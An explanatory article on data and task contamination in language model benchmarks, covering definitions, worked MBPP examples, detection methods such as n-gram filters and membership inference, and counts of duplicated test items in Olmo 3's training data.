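# Data contamination and task contamination in language model training, and what they imply for generalisation

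## What is the difference between data contamination and task contamination?

Data contamination and task contamination are two problems in testing language models, and both involve the model's training text. In data contamination, the training text included the test questions. In task contamination, it included other questions of the same kind, even though the tester presents the model as new to that kind of question.

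A language model is a program that continues text, and developers build it in two phases. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, so that the model better predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, documents and computer code. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour through finetuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones. The training corpus is all the text used in both phases. Many developers keep their corpus secret, but the Allen Institute for AI disclosed the one for its model Olmo 3. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) list its contents in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*: about six terabytes in the main pretraining mix, some 2 million prompts with answers for finetuning,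 and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced one called MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). It holds 974 short Python exercises, most of them a single sentence long, and a model's program counts as correct if it passes the exercise's test cases. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a study of models that repair their own programs, reports that 500 of the problems are for testing, 374 for training, 90 for validation (checking choices made along the way) and 10 for worked examples in prompts.

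### Why a test needs items kept out of training

The reason for such a division comes from statistical learning theory. Suppose that problems x and their correct answers y come from some population P. The quantity of interest for a model f is its expected error on that population,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Nobody can compute R(f) directly, since nobody has the whole population. The average error on the training items is no substitute. Training chose f precisely so as to make that number small, and a lookup table that stores every training answer would bring it to zero while failing on everything else. The average error on n fresh items, drawn from P independently of the training, is a fair estimate: its expected value equals R(f). Its standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the model's success rate, which for 500 items and a success rate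 of 50% comes to 2.2 percentage points.

The equality holds only if f does not depend on the test items. Once they enter the training corpus, f depends on them, and the estimate acquires a bias that a larger test does not remove. (Even a clean test estimates performance only on P, not on problems from other populations.) Spiesberger and colleagues, who trace the framework to Vladimir Vapnik's work of 1991, claim that nobody has yet tried a true separation of training and test data for language models. Text is gathered from the web indiscriminately, so test data has to be filtered out afterwards.

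### Li and Flanigan's two definitions

The distinction between data contamination and task contamination comes from Li and Flanigan's *Task Contamination* (2024), which uses it to question the early successes of GPT-3 and its contemporaries on supposedly unfamiliar tasks. In the paper, "test data contamination" means that the pretraining data includes test examples and their labels (the correct answers), while "task contamination" means that it includes training examples for the task. Task contamination matters for results that researchers describe as zero-shot or few-shot. These terms usually mean that the prompt contains no worked examples, or only a few. Li and Flanigan also require that the model saw none, or only those few, in training.

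MBPP's split into training and test problems illustrates the difference. Suppose a developer finetunes a model on the 374 training problems and reports its score on the 500 test problems. This is how the split is meant to be used. If the developer calls the score a zero-shot result, the description is false, because the model was trained on examples of the task, but the score is still a fair estimate of how well the model does on new MBPP problems. Data contamination, where the test problems themselves appear in the training data, would make that estimate unreliable.

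So task contamination depends on the claim being made as well as the training data, and on how broadly the task is defined. According to *Dr. Boot*, researchers often train a model on APPS, a collection of harder programming problems, and then use MBPP as the zero-shot or few-shot test. Such a model is new to the task if the task is "MBPP problems", but not if it is "writing a program from a description". The definition of task contamination alone does not settle which reading to use. In their searches, Li and Flanigan counted any example that demonstrates the task, which is a fairly broad reading.

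Other papers draw the boundaries differently. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, defines data contamination as the presence of benchmark samples in pretraining data. It includes Li and Flanigan's finding under this definition, although that finding concerns other examples of the task. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) explicitly combines the two concepts. Its third level, "domain-level contamination", covers training data from roughly the same distribution as the test, such as a second random split of the same benchmark, so even legitimate use of MBPP's training problems would count. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) separates them, defining contamination as any leak that gives a signal for the correct answer to at least one test example. It calls practice on related datasets "prior task understanding"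 and does not count it as contamination, though it grants that such practice may invalidate a zero-shot claim.

From here on, data contamination means that a model's training corpus contains a benchmark's own test items, in any wording. Task contamination means that a model is presented as new to a task, but its training corpus contains examples of that task other than the benchmark's test items.

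### One problem at five distances

Item 297 of MBPP reads: "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." A nested list contains other lists, and flattening [0, 10, [20, 30], 40] gives [0, 10, 20, 30, 40]. The benchmark's reference solution keeps a stack of lists to empty, removes their elements one at a time, puts any element that is itself a list on the stack, and reverses the result at the end.

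The simplest form of data contamination is an exact duplicate, where the training corpus contains this sentence and this solution word for word, apart from formatting. Maarten Bosma, one of the MBPP authors, checked their training data for such duplicates. If there is one, a correct answer shows that the model can produce the solution, but recall alone would explain that. The model might have solved the problem without the copy, but we can't tell from the score.

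A near-exact duplicate states the same problem with small changes. For example, w3resource, an exercise site, includes the problem "Flatten a given nested list structure". Its function is called flatten_list, as in MBPP, but its sample list is different. The exercise is undated, so it is unclear whether either text derives from the other. A model trained on that page would still have to fit its answer to MBPP's test cases, but that is a very small step, so this is also called data contamination.

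Spiesberger and colleagues give a less similar example, found in Dolmino, one of Olmo 3's pretraining datasets. It is a Python function with a short note describing its input as a list that may contain other lists and its output as a flattened list of all elements. It doesn't contain the sentence from MBPP, and it uses a different method. The function goes through the elements and calls itself on each one that is a list, with no stack or reversal. This training item is a semantic duplicate, meaning that its wording differs from the test item's, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Training on such items is soft contamination, which is still a form of data contamination. A correct answer would show that the model can connect a one-line request with a method from its training data, but not that it could have devised the method.

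How much "suffices" covers is open to dispute. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 1,200 of their MBPP pairs by form. It classed 2.2% as near-verbatim restatements and 19.3% as paraphrases in the same language. In the largest group, 42.9%, the problem statements differed but the same algorithm solved both. One of the pairs they print matches an MBPP item with a training exercise. The MBPP item is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string, and the exercise is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The two are the same problem once each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1. But a model trained on the exercise has to make that translation before its training helps, so a correct answer is evidence of more than recall.

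Other exercises of the same kind are one step further from the test problem. Examples are the next exercise on w3resource, which is to remove consecutive repeated elements from a list, and MBPP's 374 training problems. None of them shows how to flatten a list. Training on them is task contamination if someone presents the model as new to short Python exercises, and otherwise it is ordinary training. A correct answer shows that the model solved a problem it had not trained on, of a type it had practised. How strongly this demonstrates generalisation may depend on the amount of practice. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) presents a thought experiment in which one model has trained on 3 questions in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and another has trained on 10,000. Solving the fourth question may take real multi-step reasoning, while solving the 10,001st may be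 closer to filling in a familiar pattern. The paper gives no number at which this change happens. Some exercises are also hard to classify as the same problem or a different one. Adding up all the integers in a nested list, another item from the Olmo 3 data, requires the same walk through the inner lists as flattening and differs only in keeping a total.

The last category is general Python text, such as manuals, library code and discussions of what a list is. According to Palavalli and colleagues, this text contributes to language understanding and is neither kind of contamination. If a model had seen only this kind of Python text, a correct answer would show that it had worked out the method from its knowledge of the language, as a strict zero-shot claim requires. Such evidence is hard to get because any large collection of Python code from the web is likely to include functions that flatten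 lists.

### Sorting contamination by the remedy it defeats

These distances measure how closely a training text resembles a test item. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) uses a more practical criterion, sorting cases by which precaution fails to stop them. It divides contamination that arrives through training into four types, according to what the training text is about.

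| Type | What the training text is about | What closes it | What it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any form | Keeping the items private; filtering them out of the corpus | – |
| Derivative | The documents from which someone wrote the item | Tracking sources; items whose answer no single source states | Keeping the items private |
| Temporal | The event that settled the answer | Questions still open when the training data ends | Tracking sources |
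| Distributional | The pattern that the items share | Altered or regenerated items, with the change in score reported | Writing new items after the training data ends |

Angulo and colleagues' example of derivative contamination is a private clinical genomics benchmark whose questions never leaked but were written from published case reports that are on the web. Temporal contamination occurs when a model is asked to predict something, such as which gene causes a disease, and its training data already includes the discovery. In distributional contamination, a new item follows an old template, as when a newly written word problem has a familiar structure. To control for this, they propose that testers choose a set of harmless changes before scoring, such as new names or numbers, and report the difference in score. A difference larger than chance is evidence of distributional contamination,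 but not proof. They add a fifth type, acquired contamination, in which a model finds answers during the test run. This is a fault in how the test is conducted, not in the training data.

Angulo and colleagues place task contamination in two different parts of this scheme. Their main table lists it as an older name for the temporal type, while their appendix puts task-level overlap under the distributional type. The appendix fits Li and Flanigan's definition better. Li and Flanigan used dataset release dates as evidence, but they suspected that the corpus contained examples of the task rather than news of how an event turned out.

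The scheme is also largely untried. Two outside coders applied it to system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. In the main round of 29 documents, their agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the variables, where 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly every entry for the derivative and distributional types was "absent", so the exercise could not show whether two people would recognise those types when they occurred.

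### Does a private test set close only the first type?

Angulo and colleagues mainly conclude from the scheme that a private test set protects only against direct contamination. This is partly true by definition, because they classify an exposure as direct if holding the benchmark out would have prevented it, and as another type if not. Their substantive claim is that the other routes exist and matter.

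MBPP item 297, which requires flattening a nested list, is an example. Keeping MBPP private in 2021 would have kept copies of it out of training corpora, but it would not have affected older texts that contain the same tasks. A Brazilian university's course folder labelled 2009 contains *Flatten a nested list structure*, an exercise in the programming language Prolog. Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar case in the Olmo 3 data, a Java program from 2018 that reverses the vowels in a word, as MBPP item 131 requires.

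These cases also show a gap in the scheme, because sorting contamination by remedy leaves no good category for independent duplicates. The Java program is not direct contamination under the rule, since keeping the benchmark private would not have kept the program out of the training data. It is not derivative either, since nothing suggests that anyone wrote item 131 from it. There is no event for it to report. It also doesn't fit the distributional type, which covers texts about no single item, because it solves a particular item exactly. Such duplicates are probably common for simple problems.

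Experimental evidence supports the distributional route. When Spiesberger and colleagues finetuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the murder mysteries in MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles, accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Training on similar items can therefore contaminate the score on an item that was itself kept out of training. However, the similar items here came from the benchmark itself, and would not have been available for training if the benchmark had been wholly private.

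Keeping a benchmark secret can also do a good deal to prevent task contamination if its format is unusual, because nobody can write practice items for a pattern they have not seen. Even though MuSR is public, the same researchers found nothing resembling its puzzles in Olmo 3's post-training data or in a 1% sample of its pretraining data. Secrecy can do very little for a benchmark made of problems that programming teachers have been setting for years.

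Keeping test items private protects against direct contamination only until they are released, and testing can itself release them. Anyone who runs a private test on a company's model over the internet sends the questions to that company. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate by Simone Balloccu and others that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets this way. Li and Flanigan suspected that this had happened with FOMC, a dataset of central-bank texts. It was officially released after the training data for the GPT-3 models had been collected, yet later GPT-3 models scored notably well on it. The dataset's authors had tested it on GPT-3 beforehand, and OpenAI may have trained on what they typed in. A question sent on its own doesn't include the answer, but a few-shot prompt contains worked examples with their answers.

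## How is contamination found, and what do the methods miss?

Test questions can enter a training corpus in several ways besides being typed into a company's model. Benchmark authors publish their test files on code-hosting sites, where web crawlers collect them. Forum users post test problems with worked solutions. Researchers copy items into new datasets, which developers then train on. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), copies of a new benchmark spread quickly through all of these channels. Even a benchmark with restricted access may enter a corpus through a dataset assembled from other datasets.

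Test items can also enter training data through synthetic text. Developers often have language models rephrase existing text to produce more of it, and Spiesberger and colleagues point out that this creates semantic duplicates on a large scale. If the source text contains a test item, the rephrased versions probably will too, in different words. Distillation, in which one model trains on another model's answers, can pass on test items in a similar way.

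How a test item enters the training data affects which methods can find it. A crawled test file contains the items word for word and in their published order. A forum post usually contains a single problem, perhaps retold from memory. A synthetic rewrite may share almost no wording with the original.

### Searching a corpus for matching text

A developer who has the training corpus can search it for test items before or after training. Before training, the developer can remove matching text from the corpus, which is called decontamination. After training, the developer can recompute the score without the test items that have a match.

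*Unveiling the Spectrum of Data Contamination in Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI handled contamination for GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI removed training text that shared a run of 13 words (a 13-gram) with a test set, then later checked for overlap using runs of 8 to 13 words, depending on the length of the benchmark's items. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) lists the rules developers used afterwards. For GPT-4, OpenAI checked three random 50-character strings from each test item. For PaLM, Google counted an item as contaminated if more than 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the corpus. For Llama 2, Meta looked for longer runs and allowed up to four mismatches.

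MinHash is another standard technique, which programmers use mainly to find near-identical documents. It estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts, which is the number of distinct words (or short runs of words) that both contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Computing it for every pair of texts in a large corpus would take too long. MinHash instead assigns a pseudo-random number to each word and keeps only the lowest number in each text. The probability that two texts have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matches over many different numberings gives an estimate. A filter then removes texts whose estimated similarity to another text is above some threshold, such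 as 0.8.

An invented test item shows what these checks can and can't catch: "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in total that day?" Suppose the corpus contains two altered copies. The first only changes "in the afternoon" to "during the afternoon". The second rewords the whole problem: "A baker sold 12 loaves before noon and double that number after lunch. What was her total for the day?" The answer is 36 in every version.

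| Check | One word changed | Full rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Any shared run of 13 words (GPT-3) | Missed | Missed |
| Three random strings of 50 characters (GPT-4) | Caught about two times in three | Missed |
| More than 70% of 8-word runs shared (PaLM) | Missed (10 of 18 runs) | Missed (0 of 18) |
| Run of more than 10 words, up to four mismatches (Llama 2) | Caught | Missed |
| Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8, single words | Caught (20/21 = 0.95) | Missed (9/31 = 0.29) |

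The changed word is the thirteenth of 25, so every run of 13 words includes it, and this one substitution gets the copy past GPT-3's filter. The 50-character check may or may not catch the copy, depending on which strings are sampled, because only 23 of the 74 possible strings avoid the changed word. The Jaccard comparison catches it because it compares single words. With runs of five words, the similarity would fall to 16/26, or 0.62, and the comparison would miss the lightly edited copy too. The full rewording shares no run longer than two words with the test item and no string longer than 11 characters. None of the checks comes close to catching it, although a model that had learned to solve the reworded version could solve the test item.

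Shorter runs catch more. With 8-word runs, a single match would have been enough to flag the lightly edited copy. Singh and colleagues compared four matching rules on 13 benchmarks, using seven models from the older Llama 1 and Pythia families. They needed a way to tell a good rule from a bad one, so they defined the estimated performance gain,

EPG = score on the whole benchmark − score on the items marked clean,

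and preferred rules that produced a larger gain, on the grounds that contamination worth finding should have raised the score. By this standard, runs longer than 8 tokens (words or pieces of words) missed contaminated items on nearly every benchmark. So did ignoring text that occurred only once in the corpus. Counting only the longest match worked better than adding up all the matches, since adding them up gives a high score to any item composed of stock phrases. The measure is correlational, though. If the marked items happen to be easier than the rest, the gain will be positive without any help from contamination.

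Matching can also flag too many items. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, the GPT-3 evaluation flagged over 90% of the items in some benchmarks. A benchmark that includes passages copied from the web would produce such matches even if none of its questions or answers had leaked.

### How many reworded copies do the filters remove?

To find reworded copies, a search has to compare meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists, u·v / (|u||v|), measures how close the texts are. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total, which took two days on eight H100 processors. At that rate, the full pretraining corpus would have taken roughly 200 days on the same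 processors.

A high similarity score does not prove that two items are duplicates. Only 60% to 85% of pairs scoring above 0.8 were duplicates. The researchers therefore took up to 100 of the closest matches for each test item from each dataset and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge every pair. A stronger model rechecked the pairs it flagged.

The judge also makes mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that the judge identified at least 96% of the pairs in which both texts set the same task. It did worse when the test problem was a special case of the training problem, missing 30.4% of these pairs for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs in any non-duplicate category as duplicates.

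They then reproduced the filters that developers have published, along with some standard alternatives, and ran them on the confirmed duplicates.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: 50-character strings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash (0.8) with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
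| All filters combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than about 6.5% of the pairs. Two other methods designed for code, which the researchers ran only on MBPP, removed about 0.2% each. The Claude Opus 4.5 pipeline searches for runs of 20 words, which may explain why it caught so much less than the 13-gram filters.

Part of this failure follows from the choice of pairs. The language model that sorted pairs by form classified 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs as sharing only an algorithm, and no text filter is designed to catch those. The CodeForces judge also used a looser standard than the paper's definition of a duplicate, because it was asked whether the training problem could help with the test problem, not whether it would suffice. The Olmo team had already decontaminated its data, which may have removed the easiest duplicates before the search began. The percentages therefore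 don't measure how well the filters work on raw web text or on exact copies.

But the filters also missed copies they were designed to catch. The same sorting classed 15.3% of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs, or about 176, as nearly word-for-word restatements. All the filters together removed 125 pairs, so even if all 125 were nearly word-for-word, about 50 such restatements passed every filter.

A judge could in principle replace the filters, but running one over a whole corpus takes a lot of compute. Spiesberger and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate their judge, and these models found 89% of the duplicates in a validation set for MBPP and 84% in one for CodeForces. The labels came from the original judge, so the smaller models probably repeat its errors.

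### Membership tests and their weaknesses

Outsiders can't search the corpus of a closed model. What they can sometimes do is examine the probabilities that the model assigns to a text, and infer from these whether the text was in its training data. This is called membership inference. One well-known method is Min-K% Prob, which Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023. For a text x with tokens x₁, x₂, and so on, the score is

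Min-K%(x) = (1/|M|) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens xᵢ in M,

where M is the k% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model did not predict. If the model has memorised the text, even those words should have fairly high probabilities. Take a ten-token sentence with k = 20, so that M has two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05, the score is (−3.91 − 3.00)/2 = −3.45. If they are 0.3 and 0.4, it is −1.06, which suggests that the model has seen the sentence.

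It is hard to know how high a score must be to indicate that a model was trained on a text. A sentence made of common phrases gets a high score even from a model that was not trained on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, notes that the calibration of such methods can change with the model family, how the model splits text into tokens, and the texts used for comparison.

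In 2024 Duan and colleagues tested membership inference systematically. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), they found that the scores of seen and unseen texts could be hard to separate in modern models, so the tests often did little better than guessing. One plausible reason is that processing a text once, among trillions of other tokens, changes the model's probabilities very little. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) also cites a 2025 result that membership signals may become much less informative at the scale of pretraining.

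Testing a whole dataset is easier than testing a single text, because the noise averages out. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measured how well several methods separate datasets a model trained on from datasets it did not. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen seen dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 50%. Across 13 models, Min-K% Prob reached 78.5%, a method based on text compression reached 89.6%, and their own method, CoDeC, reached 99.9%.

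CoDeC measures how the model's predictions change when it sees other items from the same dataset first. For each item, the tester records the average log-probability the model gives its tokens, then measures it again with another item from the dataset placed before it. The extra example usually helps the model predict the style and content of the next item if the dataset is unfamiliar, but if the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds little and can disrupt recall. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which the extra example lowered the log-probability.

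The 99.9% may be partly due to the choice of data. The unseen datasets all appeared after the models' training ended, and many were of a different kind from the seen ones, so a method could separate the two groups without detecting whether a model had trained on them. In a second experiment, which is better evidence, the researchers finetuned four models on chosen datasets, including ones the models had not seen before, and the score rose above 90% every time.

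CoDeC's score does not show which texts a model trained on. A model finetuned on part of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, also had high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it had never seen. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not prove that the dataset was in the corpus. CoDeC could therefore flag a model that had legitimately trained on MBPP's 374 training problems.

### The ordering test and completion prompts

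Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 that gives a proper p-value. Most benchmarks come as a file of items in some order, and usually the order has no meaning. If a model has not seen the file, the published order should be no more probable to it than any other. The tester joins the items in their published order, records the log-probability of the whole sequence, and repeats this for m random shuffles. If b of the shuffles are at least as probable as the published order, then

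p = (1 + b) / (1 + m).

Suppose the published order scores higher than all of 99 shuffles. Then p = 1/100 = 0.01, because if the model had not seen the file, each of the 100 orders would be equally likely to come first. If four shuffles had scored at least as high as the published order, p would be 0.05. A tester who runs this test on 100 clean benchmarks should still expect about one p-value as low as 0.01.

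A low p-value is strong evidence that the model trained on the file, but a high one is only weak evidence that it did not. The test works only if the items appeared in the corpus together and in their published order, so it would miss problems scattered over forum posts, a shuffled copy of the file, and semantic duplicates. It also fails for benchmarks with a meaningful order, such as from easy to hard, because a model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen it.

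Some companies don't release token probabilities either, so researchers have only the model's answers to examine. They can give the model the beginning of a test item and ask for the rest, or mix the original item with slightly altered versions and ask which is the original. Deng and colleagues describe another method, TS-Guessing, which hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. A capable model can work out the right answer, but it would rarely produce the exact wording of a wrong option unless it had seen the question.

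These prompts work best on long or unusual items. Given "Write a function to flatten a given", many programmers would continue with "nested list structure", so a correct completion of MBPP item 297 would be very weak evidence of contamination. A failed completion is also weak evidence against it, because training on an item may have improved the model's answer without enabling it to recite the question. For the same reason, tests that look for exact strings detect semantic duplicates poorly.

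### How reinforcement learning hides the evidence

Likelihood-based tests assume that training on a text makes it more probable. This holds for pretraining and for finetuning on worked examples. Reinforcement learning makes the model's own rewarded answers more likely, but it does not directly raise the probability of the problem's wording or the published solution. A model can therefore practise on a test item during reinforcement learning without the rise in probability that Min-K% Prob is designed to detect.

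*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) is, by its own account, the first systematic study of this case. No existing test set isolated contamination in the reinforcement learning phase, so the researchers built one, RL-MIA, from mathematics and logic tasks. They also propose a detection method, Self-Critique.

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained word-for-word copies of about half the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues found the copies because the Allen Institute for AI had published the data, and the Olmo team has since fixed the error. Outsiders could not have run this search on a closed model, whose training data is unpublished.

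Reinforcement learning may also obscure contamination that occurred in earlier training phases, because it changes the probabilities that likelihood-based tests rely on. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box*, this optimisation erases the traditional likelihood signals. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) contaminates models before they become reasoning models, then compares their log-probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. Methods that compare scores instead, such as ConStat or a comparison by release date, do not depend on these probabilities.

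A negative result means little without a description of the test. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that evaluators report "no contamination detected" as the result of one method used with one level of access, not as evidence that the corpus is clean. Angulo and colleagues argue that the contamination status of closed models is often unknown, since no outside test can verify that the corpus and the benchmark do not overlap.

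### What developers disclose

This leaves the developers as the main source of information. Spiesberger and colleagues collected the decontamination methods disclosed for nine models or model families, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all of these methods look for matching runs of text, which are between 10 and 20 words long where the length is known. Only Google, for Gemini 2.5, mentions a method based on meaning, and it gives no details. Newer releases often refer to older documents or do not mention decontamination.

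Angulo and colleagues measured disclosure in the audit they used to try out their five types. They started with 41 documents and kept 38: 12 system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models), 19 benchmark papers and 7 reports by outside evaluators. Two coders found the first capability score in each document and recorded whether it fully described, partly described or left out the precautions behind that score.

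Only 5% of the documents fully described a precaution against direct contamination, such as a search for overlap or a private test set. Counting partial descriptions raises the figure to 21%. For derivative contamination, where the model has trained on the texts used to write the test items, the figures were 0% and 11%. No document addressed all five types of contamination.

Coding only the first score probably makes disclosure look worse than it is. A system card may report dozens of evaluations, and the coders gave no credit for precautions that applied only to later ones. But the rule does keep long and short documents comparable.

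A bigger problem is that the coders agreed little beyond chance. Angulo and colleagues measured this with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For direct contamination, the coders gave the same code 69% of the time, but κ was only 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.63. When one coder coded five documents a second time, κ was 0.84, so random slips by that coder explain little of the disagreement between coders.

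Some disagreements began with the choice of benchmark. The coders picked the same one to examine in only 25 of the 35 documents that both included. One of the paper's authors had to settle 98 of the 280 entries for those 35 documents. The 5% figure, which amounts to two documents, is therefore uncertain. Even on the more generous count, about four-fifths of the documents described no check on whether the items behind their first score had been in the training data.

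## How often do test tasks have exact or near-exact copies in training data?

Olmo 3's training data is public, so researchers can count how many test items have copies in it. Spiesberger and colleagues did this for four benchmarks and found that the share of items with a copy ranged from 0% to 100%.

| Benchmark | Test items | Copies in the Olmo 3 data |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 257 short Python exercises | Semantic duplicates of 100% |
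| CodeForces | 468 competitive programming problems | Semantic duplicates of 75.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 logic puzzles | Exact duplicates of at least 49.5% |
| MuSR | 250 murder mysteries | None found |

These counts come from the embedding search described earlier, which compared each test item with roughly 350 million pieces of text from the post-training data and the pretraining sample. The post-training data includes finetuning examples, reinforcement learning prompts, and 260,000 preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The language model judged only the matches for MBPP and CodeForces, and the researchers inspected those for MuSR and ZebraLogic themselves.

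For 90% of the MBPP exercises, the closest match was a duplicate, and every exercise had at least one duplicate among the 100 closest matches from each dataset. Only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, though the judge found at least one in the top 100 for 75.9% of them. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

MuSR's closest matches had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. This is expected, because each story was generated from a tree of invented facts, and nobody is likely to have written the same story independently. But failing to find a text in a 1% sample is weak evidence that it is absent from the full pretraining data. If a text occurs ten times in the full data, the chance that at least one copy lands in the sample is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%.

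### ZebraLogic in the reinforcement learning data

A ZebraLogic puzzle gives clues about several people and details such as their drinks, pets and favourite colours, and the solver has to work out who has what. The copies in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data were concentrated among the larger puzzles. About 70% of those with a grid of four by four or more had a copy. The Olmo team has since fixed the error, but it is unclear how the copies got past Olmo's filter, which looks for shared runs of 13 words and should catch exact copies easily.

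The Olmo team reported ZebraLogic scores of 18% after finetuning, 28.4% after training on the preference pairs, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the last rise probably came from training on the test puzzles. It may have, but the score had already risen by ten points in the preference phase, where they found no copies, so an ordinary improvement in reasoning could also account for the last 4.5 points.

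### Are the counts too low or too high?

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures for MBPP and CodeForces lower bounds. They searched only 1% of the pretraining data and stopped at a fixed number of matches, and their judge missed some real duplicates.

The judge also made mistakes in the other direction, though, and these matter more than they seem to. On MBPP it accepted 4.5% of the pairs that the researchers had labelled as unrelated. That is a low error rate for a single pair, but an exercise counts as duplicated if even one of its 100 matches passes. Suppose that all 100 matches were in fact unrelated and that the judge's errors were independent. The chance that it would wrongly accept at least one is

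1 − (1 − 0.045)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

So a judge this accurate could falsely identify duplicates for nearly every exercise, even in a corpus that contained none. The first judge's results alone are not enough to support the 100% figure.

The finding is supported by the second check, in which a stronger model should have removed many of the errors. The 90% figure for the closest matches is also much harder to attribute to errors. If the judge mislabels 4.5% of unrelated pairs as duplicates, then even with five chances per exercise, one for each dataset, it would produce a false duplicate for only about 21% of exercises. The 4.5% is a rough estimate from 20 unrelated pairs that the judge assessed ten times each.

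The number of duplicates per exercise is less clear. Spiesberger and colleagues judged a sample of the MBPP matches in the top 0.1% by similarity and found that 40% were duplicates. From this they estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given exercise (0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004). If that rate held across all 350 million texts they searched, each exercise would have about 140,000 duplicates. Elsewhere they put the number between tens and a hundred. The smaller number probably counts only the pairs that the judge confirmed, but the gap is large enough to leave the rate uncertain.

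### How much depends on the definition

The counts also depend on what qualifies as a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted their pairs by form and found that only about 30% of the MBPP pairs and 27% of the CodeForces pairs were the same task in different words or another language. The rest were duplicates under a broader definition, mostly because the training problem was more general than the test problem or shared only an algorithm with it.

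A stricter definition might not change the result much for MBPP, since an exercise with dozens of duplicates probably has a plain rewording among them, but it would for CodeForces. The researchers confirmed 1,150 pairs there, and 27% of these is about 312. Even if each belonged to a different test problem, they would cover only two-thirds of the 468 problems. The real share is probably well below that, because some problems have several copies.

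One of the CodeForces pairs illustrates what the broader definition includes. In the test problem, the input is a list of the whole numbers from 1 to n in some order, and the task is to count the pairs of positions i and j where the product of the two entries is divisible by i × j. The training problem has the same task for any list of positive integers. A correct solution to the training problem therefore also gives the right answers for the test problem, but it may be too slow, because the test problem has lists of up to 500,000 entries and the training problem only 100,000.

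A duplicate may also come with a wrong answer. The MBPP judge's instructions were to compare the tasks and ignore any solutions. One of the printed pairs matches MBPP's exercise on the volume of a sphere with a C function that computes (4/3) × π × r³. In C, dividing the integers 4 and 3 gives 1, so the function returns a volume that is a quarter too small. In another pair, the training text restates a CodeForces game in which Bob tries to keep Alice's score low, but the program that follows has Bob choose moves that make it high. A model might still learn something useful from such texts, but the share of test items with a duplicate overstates how many correct solutions the model saw.

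### Earlier searches found fewer copies

Two older studies used narrower definitions and searched less data. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced the combination of an embedding search and a language-model judge, and used it to look for rewordings of HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that OpenAI's researchers wrote by hand. They found copies of 8% to 18% of the problems in samples of two pretraining datasets, RedPajama and StarCoder-Data. They also found rewordings of 21 of the problems (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a finetuning dataset that GPT-3.5 generated.

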